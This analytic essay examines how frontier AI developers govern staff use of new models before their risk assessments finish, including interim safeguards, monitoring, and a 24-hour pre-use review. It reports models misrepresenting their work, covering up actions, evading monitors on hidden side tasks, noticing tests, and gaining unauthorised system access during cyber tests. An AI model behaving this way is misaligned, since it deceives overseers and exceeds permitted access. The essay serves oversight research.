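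For its automated research threshold, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company only expects, as well as one it has observed. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a second amendment to its prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company called the assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading.

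The November determination did not bar staff from using any model. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's plans at this threshold include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. The policy also requires outside review of any Risk Report that is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Because the determination rested on future models, Anthropic could argue that none of its present models is highly capable and that the review requirement does not yet apply.

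Two commitments in an appendix to version 3.4 could delay internal use. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will also delay until its own safeguards match theirs. The first commitment can apply before the model exists, and so before day 1. But Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either commitment applies.

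### Large-scale internal use

A rule triggered when staff use reaches a certain scale would be the most relevant to this question. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have such a rule, but both rules apply only to a model that has already reached a threshold.

OpenAI's relevant rule applies to models with High hacking ability. On day 10 the company could give the example model to all its employees, because nobody has yet found it to be High. On day 40 it would have to add safeguards against misalignment to allow use on that scale, or cut access back. The main text of the framework gives no figure for "large-scale". Two thousand people asking the model questions would probably qualify. It is harder to say whether ten researchers running fifty thousand automated agents would, although that gives a misaligned model far more opportunity to do harm. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*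 qualifies the requirement for misalignment safeguards with "probably", which suggests that even close readers were unsure what OpenAI had promised.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach either of its two thresholds for machine learning research. A safety case is a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google DeepMind had previously reviewed one only before external launches of models that had reached a relevant threshold. One of the research thresholds is for a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other is for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. For models that reached the biological weapons or cyberattack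 thresholds, version 3.0 still provided for a safety case review only before an external launch.

For the example model, Google DeepMind's rule sets no requirements on day 1. It also permits wide use on day 10, unless the lab already knows that the model has reached one of the two research thresholds. From day 40, the lab needs an adequate safety case for large-scale internal deployment, but small-scale use can continue without one.

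Developers can confirm that a model has crossed some thresholds only after staff have used it. Google DeepMind, for example, can confirm that a model has accelerated AI progress only after people have used it for research. Similarly, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent. If the leading indicator is not met first, OpenAI will have relied on the model for months before it can determine that the model has reached the Critical level.

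Anthropic's version of this trigger is its clause on large-scale, fully autonomous research, which affects only what the next Risk Report must cover. The company's chief executive has since gone further than the policy by announcing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a trial 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

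The frameworks that four other large developers published in 2025 also allow staff to use a model before its assessment is finished. Meta has the clearest rule about internal access. Once it assesses a model as high-risk, it limits access to a core research team and does not release the model. At the critical level, it stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. These limits follow the assessment, so they would begin on day 40 in the example. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce, so the pause also depends on finding the risk first. Amazon promised not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The main deployment criterion at xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, is how often a model answers dangerous requests, with a limit of 1 in 20. This measures whether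 a product refuses and gives little guidance on what employees may do with an unfinished version.

### Whether silence means permission

On one reading, a framework allows whatever it doesn't forbid. There is good evidence that developers read their own rules this way. OpenAI requires some safeguards for "external deployment" and others for "large-scale internal deployment", so it evidently considered internal use and chose where to restrict it. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies when the company determines that it has "an internally deployed model" with greater risks, which implies that staff are already using the model by then. Its promise to look back at internal deployment decisions implies the same. Anthropic has also explicitly set a different standard for internal use since 2024. Version 2.0 of its policy required intensive attack testing before general release but only access controls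 and monitoring for employees and other trusted users.

This reading is less useful for working out what employees may actually do, because a public framework is only one of the rules inside a company. Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", and the policy doesn't exclude internal ones. Staff may also need permission from a security team or a manager. A framework that doesn't forbid early use leaves the decision to these people, and outsiders can't see how they make it.

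The other reading is that a general promise to keep risk acceptable already covers the pending period, so a separate rule is unnecessary. Anthropic's policy supported this reading well until February 2026. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. That commitment depended on what a model could do, whether or not anyone had discovered it yet. If the example model was capable of causing a catastrophe on day 10, letting staff use it without adequate safeguards would have broken the promise, even though the company didn't learn of the danger until day 40.

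Version 3.0 withdrew the promise in that form. Anthropic explained that a developer that paused alone might let less careful competitors set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include a demanding standard for internal use. Once AI can automate research, even a malicious employee with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the controls should apply to the chief executive too. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Two commitments still cover the pending period. Anthropic must explain in a later Risk Report why the benefits justified the risks. It also makes a softer commitment to keep its practices in line with the safeguards in its last Risk Report, or else track and report any changes. Those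 practices would cover a new internal model from its first day.

OpenAI still has general promises of the older kind. Its duties apply to a model that "reaches" High or Critical, which taken literally means they begin when the model gains the ability. If the finding on day 40 showed that the example model had been Critical since day 1, OpenAI would have been in breach for 39 days without knowing it. The framework's procedures suggest a narrower meaning, under which a model reaches a threshold when the Safety Advisory Group concludes that it has, and OpenAI would not have been in breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't resolve the matter, because it refers to evaluating risks "before deployment" without distinguishing staff from customers.

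The first reading is the better guide to what developers can do on day 10 without breaking a specific rule. The second is more useful afterwards, when critics, boards and perhaps courts can use it to judge early use that went badly. An employee can't apply it on day 10, because whether to open the new model depends on a fact that the company won't establish for another 30 days.

| Developer | What triggers the rule | May staff use come first? |
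|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own determination that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks | Yes. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of the determination |
| Anthropic | A highly capable model, present or imminent, plus strong evidence about competitors | Not if the conditions hold and a delay is needed |
| OpenAI | Deployment of an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even internally | Only after automated tests, but possibly before the full determination |
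| OpenAI | A High finding | Yes. Afterwards it needs security controls, and for hacking ability also misalignment safeguards for large-scale use |
| OpenAI | A Critical finding or forecast | Yes, but with extra safeguards from the time of the forecast. A finding halts development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Large-scale internal use of a model at a machine learning research threshold | Yes, until the lab finds that the model has reached the threshold |
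| Meta (2025) | A high or critical risk assessment | Yes. Afterwards only a core team or a few experts keep access |
| Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (2025) | Deployment, or a risk the company can't sufficiently reduce | Yes |

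## Safeguards that apply before the decision is made

When staff use a model before anyone knows what it can do, the company has to rely on interim safeguards, which apply while a determination or the full set of required safeguards is pending. Some start only after an assessment has gone badly. Others, such as logging, can start on the first day because they don't depend on what the company knows about the model.

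### Assuming the worst

A very cautious company would treat every new model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. Anthropic adopted a limited form of this rule in version 2.2 of its policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026.

Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model started at ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic detection of misuse, and enough security to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 required defences that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and protection of the model's weights against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic wrote its standards for safe use with employees in mind as well as customers.

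To keep a model at ASL-2 after a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then raise the safeguards to ASL-3 and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4. The policy set no end date for this treatment. Anthropic expected that it might go through a long period when it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

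The rule took effect only after an assessment had failed to give a clear result. In the earlier example, staff start using a model on day 10, and the company finishes its assessment on day 40 with ambiguous results. The model moves to ASL-3 on day 40 after 30 days at ASL-2, even though the company knew less about it then. Anthropic treated doubt after testing as a reason for caution, but not the lack of testing itself.

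The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on May 22, 2025 with ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company's announcement, called them precautionary and provisional. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but could no longer do so because of Opus 4's level of knowledge about such weapons. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, and it concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, could stay at ASL-2.

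Anthropic could apply its ASL-3 safeguards at launch because it had prepared. According to its policy history, it had published a description of the planned safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. A company that started building its filters only after an ambiguous result would have had to delay the release or find a substitute for them. However, the announcement concerned the public launch, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic protected the model during any earlier use by staff.

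Treating a model as if it has crossed a capability threshold is harder when the developer hasn't defined the safeguards for that threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named a more advanced weapons threshold that Anthropic expected would require ASL-4, but left the details of ASL-4 for a future update. If Anthropic had failed to rule out that threshold, the policy would have committed it to safeguards it had not yet specified.

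Anthropic took a milder approach to automated AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the lower of the two research thresholds needed ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below this threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report contained much of the analysis that the threshold would have required.

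Version 3 keeps the ASL-3 protections but drops the automatic step from one level to the next. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. For anything beyond that, it relies on written arguments about risk. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry still put the burden of proof on the developer, calling for "a strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. However, Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

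An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal essay, *responsible scaling policy v3*. The employee expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some readers, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, including when competitors did not make similar commitments. That is true, but a company has to revise its rules in public. If it relies on its own judgement in each case instead, it may never have to explain why it didn't assume the worst.

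### Interim measures when the required safeguards are not ready

A company may know that a model needs stronger protection before that protection is ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of the policy added detail about measures short of a pause. If Anthropic couldn't implement ASL-3 immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could.

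The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a substitute that was faster or simpler to build, provided that it gave the same level of assurance as the missing safeguard. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but didn't need approval from either. The policy gave several examples:

- To prevent misuse, the company could block some of the model's answers, hand requests in a risky field to a weaker model, or make automated monitoring more sensitive.
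- To prevent theft, it could store the weights in an isolated network that served a single purpose and met the ASL-3 standard.
- If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, or delete the weights in the case of a security gap. Anthropic expected this to be rare.

The company also promised not to train a model as capable as, or more capable than, the one in question until ASL-3 security was in place. It would compare the two models during pretraining and pause if the new one became as capable. This prevented the company from building a model even more worth stealing before it had fixed the gap in its security.

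Suppose the company in the example concludes on day 40 that the model needs ASL-3, but will take three more weeks to finish its filters. Interim measures would cover days 40 to 61 but not days 10 to 40, because until day 40 the company would not have concluded that anything was missing.

The examples also differ in how much they would disrupt staff. Sending biology questions to a weaker model would hardly affect an engineer who uses the new one to write code. But if the company moved the weights to an isolated network, staff could probably no longer connect the model to the company's codebase, and much of its value comes from that connection. Executives choosing a substitute therefore have a reason to conclude that a less disruptive one gives the same assurance. The policy also told them to choose, among the options that met the safety criteria, the one that changed the customer experience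 least. It didn't specify how many days they had to act "promptly".

Under version 3.4, Anthropic is mainly expected to report a gap in protection and its effect on the overall level of risk. It should also make a strong attempt to keep ongoing changes from significantly increasing risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. If a safeguard is missing for three weeks during a pending period, that could easily count as a temporary change.

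Anthropic can still delay a model's release when its safeguards aren't ready. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause protects the public from a model with inadequate filters, but it doesn't by itself prevent employees from using that model.

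### Protections carried over from the previous model

On day 10, the example model will mostly have the protections the company built for its predecessor. These are the most dependable protections in the early weeks because they need no new decision. The new weights go into the same secured storage, and the same filters can screen prompts and answers. These protections stay in place until the company replaces them, usually because of a determination.

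Only some safeguards carry over from earlier models. A filter is a separate program that a company can put in front of any model, but a tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the model itself, so developers have to train it into each new one. Filters also protect only the tools they are connected to, so even excellent filters do nothing when an employee reaches the new model through a research tool that bypasses them.

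Protections built for earlier models may also not address a new model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 filters mainly around weapons of mass destruction. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed advanced hacking only as an ability to investigate, without setting a threshold or requiring safeguards. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, reports that the company's main policy still didn't cover hacking in spring 2026, although a separate compliance framework did. A new model with a large gain in hacking ability, such as Claude Mythos Preview, would inherit protections designed mainly against a different kind of misuse.

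A subtler problem is that a company bases the strength of its protections on what the previous model could do. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard did not aim to stop governments that targeted the company specifically, or the roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. The company's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make such attackers much more dangerous. That reasoning is sound for a model that has been tested, but its successor hasn't been tested yet, so the company is relying on a conclusion about a weaker model.

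In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap for models that could replace the world's leading weapons specialists. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, but for the industry as a whole it recommends a higher standard, with security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Protections carried over from an old model will usually be adequate if the new one is only slightly better. They are least reliable after a big jump in ability, when the decision is also likely to take longest.

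### Limits on who may use the model

A developer can reduce the danger from an unassessed model by giving fewer people access to it. This works even if nobody knows what the model can do, because fewer people could misuse whatever abilities it has. The limit can start with the first snapshot and lasts until the company opens the model to more staff, a decision that may depend on a review.

Helpful-only models, which comply with every request, need the tightest limits. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to set criteria for giving trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, and to show that other controls made up for the difference. These controls could include vetting users, restricting and monitoring their access, and keeping logs. But the requirement was part of ASL-3, so it didn't automatically apply to a model still awaiting assessment.

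Staff can use a model through a chat window without having access to its weights. In 2024, Anthropic published plans, which it called non-binding, for a system in which no employee would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. Staff would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Researchers would do most of their work through tools that let them use a model without handling the weights directly.

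The people with the most access are the hardest to guard against. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, meaning employees who had permanent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard still covered attempts by ordinary employees to steal a model, but no longer covered attempts by many of the researchers who would be working most closely with a new one.

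Meta has also changed its rules. Its 2025 framework restricted a high-risk model to a core research team. The Future of Life Institute reports that the April 2026 version replaced the instruction not to release such a model with "Deploy with mitigations". For a model at the critical level, it replaced an instruction to stop with one to develop the model with mitigations.

Restricting the model to a few users is good protection against insider misuse, but even a few researchers can run thousands of automated agents. To guard against a misaligned model, the company also has to limit what the agents can access and monitor what they do.

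### Logging and monitoring

Logs record what staff ask a model and what it does in response. A person, or more often another AI system, then has to review them. The company can do this afterwards to find out what went wrong, or while the model is working to have a chance to stop it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes both monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action before it takes effect, and states that some of the monitoring also covers training and evaluations.

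OpenAI attaches its monitoring to the tool that staff use. It told the Future of Life Institute that an advanced reasoning model reviews the work of all its standard internal coding agents and alerts the company to actions that may conflict with the user's intentions or company rules. The reviewing model has access to the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning. This system would cover a new model as soon as engineers used it in the standard tool, even if OpenAI had not yet determined its capabilities. Work outside the standard tool would need separate monitoring.

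Under Google DeepMind's framework, the lab assesses the risks of using a model internally for high-risk work if the model reaches a set level of skill at evading oversight and understanding its own situation. If the lab finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it adds monitoring of the model's reasoning. It may well monitor its models earlier, but the framework doesn't require this.

Monitoring has limits even if it covers every conversation. A reviewer weaker than the new model may not understand what the model is doing. Written reasoning is useful only if it reflects how the model reaches its decisions, and training can undermine this by rewarding reasoning that looks good. OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Some of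 the experts who graded companies for the institute had a more basic objection, that "detection is not prevention". A log may show weeks later exactly which files an agent changed, but by then other work may depend on those changes.

Outsiders know little about how widely companies monitor internal use. The institute found no public plan for such monitoring at five of the nine companies it assessed: xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

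### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The institute also surveys companies directly. In 2026 it asked them 34 questions, including three about internal deployment: whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, how much testing the company required before such use, and which safeguards it then applied. The institute defined broad deployment as giving many teams access for normal work.

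Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the Future of Life Institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. A year earlier, only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) explains that the institute kept the same questions from one edition to the next so that readers could compare the answers.

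OpenAI answered in 2026 that outside groups had finished their safety tests after broad internal deployment. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before such deployment. OpenAI's answer covered only outside tests, so the company may have run its own.

The table compares what three companies said about the testing they require before broad internal use.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
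|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extra safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, or forecast to reach it | Internal use becomes a risk in itself once a model has High hacking ability. The company is working on evaluations, safeguards and procedures |
| Z.ai | Formal requirements, less strict than for public release | The same |
| xAI | No formal requirements | Did not respond |

OpenAI's answer changed the most. In 2025 it referred to a capability level that none of its models had reached, which implied no extra protection for any of them. In 2026 it described monitoring already running, and warned that a highly autonomous model with strong hacking skills could copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research.

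Z.ai gave the most specific list of safeguards in 2026. It said it filters misuse, keeps logs for at least 30 days, analyses all internal use for abnormal activity, and automatically edits or replaces suspicious outputs as they appear. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute had also recorded Z.ai as restricting access to helpful-only models. The 2026 answer omitted that safeguard, and because the answer is a list of ticked boxes, readers can't tell whether the company changed its practice or just filled in the form differently. Anthropic said that each safeguard depends on the product, the type of filter and harm, and the use. That is probably accurate, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about which safeguards apply to a new model on its first day.

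The survey relies on companies to describe themselves accurately. The institute let them skip questions and asked them not to share confidential information. Companies also knew that the institute would publish their answers and that its experts would consider those answers when grading. These conditions encourage companies to answer where they look good and to stay silent or vague elsewhere. xAI, which had the weakest answer about testing in the 2025 table, didn't take part in 2026.

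The institute's definitions also leave a gap. Its three questions were about broad deployment, and it classed use by teams testing or further developing a model as "development access". The questions might therefore not cover a large research group that used a new model every day to improve that same model, although this is some of the riskiest work a model can do before its determination.

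## Reviews that a model must pass before wide internal use

Logging and filters limit the damage a model can do once staff are using it. A developer can also hold a pre-use review, a set of checks that a new model must pass before wide internal use. Anthropic held its first such review in February 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, and allowed 24 hours for it.

### The earlier practice and the new step

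With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Staff could immediately use the snapshot in agentic tools such as Claude Code, the company's programming tool. They could also run it in auto mode, which lets a model carry out many actions without a person approving each one.

Letting staff use a new model before its assessment was finished was easier to justify when each model was only a little better than the last, because staff already had a fair idea of how the new one would behave. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs of a much larger jump in capabilities. It worried that a misaligned model with such abilities could damage the company's infrastructure or work against the company from the inside. It therefore kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools and gave access only to a small testing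 group.

Agentic tools were the obvious thing to withhold, because a model can do harm through them before anyone has read what it did. Waiting a day to find out more was also a short delay compared with the weeks that a full assessment takes.

### What the team checked

Staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Anthropic describes eight of them:

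- An automated auditor, an AI system that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, tested the model on a larger scale than usual.
- The team repeated the audit on a version of the model whose internal activity researchers had altered to suppress any awareness of being tested.
- Other tests measured how well the model could evade safeguards.
- The team looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, in the model's results on dangerous-capability tests.
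- Researchers measured how much the model could work out in a single pass through its network, without writing down any intermediate steps.
- The team gave the model a week's worth of real prompts that staff had written for coding agents, and monitoring software checked its responses afterwards.
- Reviewers read through the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or root cryptographic keys, the master keys that protect a company's other secrets.

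The altered version in the second check matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. In later testing, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The single-pass measurement matters because much of the monitoring inside AI companies depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and monitors learn less from that reasoning when the model can work out more without writing it down.

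The team combined its findings into one recommendation, and research leadership reviewed it before the company lifted the block on agentic use. Anthropic's account of the review doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board, or which results would have led to a refusal. Research leaders are well placed to judge this kind of evidence, but they also have a lot to gain from giving their own teams a better model.

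### The result

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case, it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them. Staff began using this early version on February 24.

The review also found that the model was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. It reasoned better in a single pass, which made it more plausible that it could plan something harmful without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. It also misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong. Anthropic judged that the model's competence made such problems harder to spot in transcripts, but that reviewers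 could still detect them.

The review therefore cleared a model that was better at avoiding monitors, even though monitoring would be one of the main safeguards during the period of use it approved. The model's refusals somewhat support that decision, but they came from tests in which a person openly pressed the model to do something harmful. The company was more worried about what the model might do unprompted, several hours into a difficult task.

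### What a day of testing could miss

Anthropic later described the exercise as a coarse check on the most acute misalignment risks. It concluded that the team had not stress-tested the model enough in long agentic tasks, which were the ones that concerned it most. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour only after the review, while monitoring internal use.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The automated auditor struggles to fake a very long working session convincingly, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need many transcripts to see one. The 24-hour limit encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures. The company also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier snapshot, to fix any technical problems before the 24 hours began.

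A harder problem is that restricting a new model to a few people makes the test period safer but less informative. A company limits access because it doesn't yet trust the model, but a few people can't give it the variety of work that thousands of employees would.

The rarer a behaviour is, the more transcripts a team must check to have a good chance of seeing it. If a behaviour appears independently in a share *p* of transcripts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* transcripts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance requires about 3 ÷ *p* transcripts. The table's figures are for a team that can produce and check 10,000 transcripts a day, a rate chosen for illustration.

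| How often the behaviour appears | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 1 day | Chance of seeing it in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1% | 10% |

The last row is realistic. Anthropic later found, through monitoring, that early versions of Mythos Preview had clearly covered up what they had done in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Over its whole alignment assessment of the model, which took far longer than a day, the company generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts.

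*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes banning all internal use except safety testing until a fixed period has passed. The shortest period it proposes is ten days. By the arithmetic above, a ten-day wait would be a large improvement for behaviour that appears once in 100,000 transcripts and a small one for behaviour that appears once in a million.

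Testers can set up situations that make bad behaviour more likely than it is in ordinary work, so they can find it sooner than the table shows. But if a behaviour appears only in long sessions on networked computers and the tests don't include any, the table is too optimistic, because the team won't see the behaviour however many days it has. More realistic tests would then help more than extra time, and Anthropic says it is investing in tests that run inside its real agentic tools.

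Replaying a week of real prompts was the most realistic check in the February review, but staff had written those prompts for older models. Once employees found that Mythos Preview was more reliable, they gave it broader permissions and checked on it less often. A replay can't capture this change, because it happens only after people come to trust the new model.

The change in use is also part of why the review could be right about the model's behaviour and still miss much of the risk. In tests that isolated a model's inclinations and decisions, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared safer than Claude Opus 4.6. The added risk came from what the new model could do and the work people therefore gave it. A review that mainly checks whether a model behaves better than the last one can give a good result even when the risk has increased.

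*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends deploying a model in stages, monitoring it live, preparing for incidents and renewing its authorisation repeatedly. For example, a company might give a new model to fifty engineers with narrow permissions, study what happens for a week, and then decide whether to give it to five hundred. This would reduce the conflict between safety and variety, since each stage adds users only after the previous one has gone well. But staging works only if someone is prepared to stop at the second stage, even after several teams have built the model into their work.

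Repeated authorisation would also deal with changes to the model itself. The February review covered the first deployable version, and Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times afterwards. The company says those changes made the model better behaved, but further training can in principle also make a model worse. The more a later snapshot differs from the one that passed, the less reviewers can infer from the earlier result.

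### Why the review was not a capability determination

Anthropic used the review to decide whether staff could start using Mythos Preview in agentic tools, not whether the model had reached any capability threshold. It published its conclusions about those thresholds in the system card on April 7. Anthropic found that the model did not meet the threshold for automated AI research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model, and judged that catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons remained low.

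The February checks could not have answered these questions, because nobody used the 24 hours to find out how much the model would help a novice make a weapon or how far it had sped up the company's research. Some checks measured abilities, such as evading safeguards, but only to judge whether the model was safe to have inside the company. The sandbagging check was also useful for the later determination, because capability tests would be misleading if the model hid its abilities.

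The two processes overlapped most on misalignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview concluded that the overall risk from misalignment was very low, but higher than for earlier models. This is consistent with the review's finding of no coherent misaligned goals, because a model without such goals can still cause more harm than its predecessor if it is more capable and people let it do more. The risk update was also more formal than the review. Anthropic wrote it to implement version 3 of its framework and gave passages it withheld from the public to an internal team that stress-tests such reports.

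Anthropic called the 24-hour review a new step in its internal deployment process and didn't present it as a requirement of its framework. The framework it adopted in February introduced requirements for Risk Reports and for Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public but non-binding goals for the company's safety work. Three weeks after publishing the system card, Anthropic amended the framework to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports. It didn't mention a pre-use review in its summary of that change or of the next one, in May.

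The company could therefore shorten or drop the review without amending its policy. In the system card, it said that the review had been worthwhile and that it would repeat it for future models. Critics can hold the company to that statement, but the statement doesn't specify a minimum length for the review or who must approve the result.

### The review after February

Anthropic's next major system card, published on June 9, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a single model with different safeguards. It has no separate section on a review before internal use, but that is weak evidence about whether one took place, since a system card mainly supports a decision about release. The card does include a test of the model's honesty on Anthropic's internal infrastructure, a setting closer to the conditions that were hard to reproduce in the February tests.

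Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section of about a page called "Pre-internal-deployment review process" in its chapter on misalignment. The section's title and its place in a regular report suggest that the review is a standing procedure and not a one-off response to an unusual model. Its inclusion may also make the review slightly harder to abandon, because the review arguably counts as one of the safeguards covered by Anthropic's soft commitment to follow its latest Risk Report or report any changes.

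But the review doesn't seem to carry much weight in Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment is low. The argument is based on eight numbered claims, and the review is not one of them. The appendix on monitoring of internal use, however, runs to more than seven pages. This emphasis on monitoring is consistent with what happened in February, when monitoring found the problems that the review had missed.

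Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check this chapter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions. Reading an internal report can reveal a weak argument, but it is a poor way to find out whether the company ran a particular test properly or ignored a bad result.

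The August report also covered Model 2, which Anthropic planned to use only internally. A pre-use review matters more for such a model because no public release will force the company to finish its other tests. The February review began in response to signs of an unusually large jump in ability, and a rule that required a review only after such signs might have missed Model 2. thezvi notes that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But the score on a measure of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers rose from 50.3% to 62.8%. Anthropic's promise to repeat the review for future models would cover a model like this, because it doesn't depend on the size of the jump.

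Testing a model can also be dangerous, even when ordinary staff have no access to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in an outside contractor's test environment let them reach the internet. A review that limits a new model to a small testing group therefore also needs a secure test environment.

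### The delayed deployment announced in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

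In his statement, Amodei did not name the model or say how long the delay was. Johnson's article gives a figure of six weeks for both the public release of a model and its use by employees, but that figure seems to belong to a different decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the delay announced that day as a delay in training a model. The company had not yet trained that model, so it can't be the one whose use the company had already limited. The delayed deployment is also separate from the pause in general releases and from the trial 14-day wait before new models do capabilities research.

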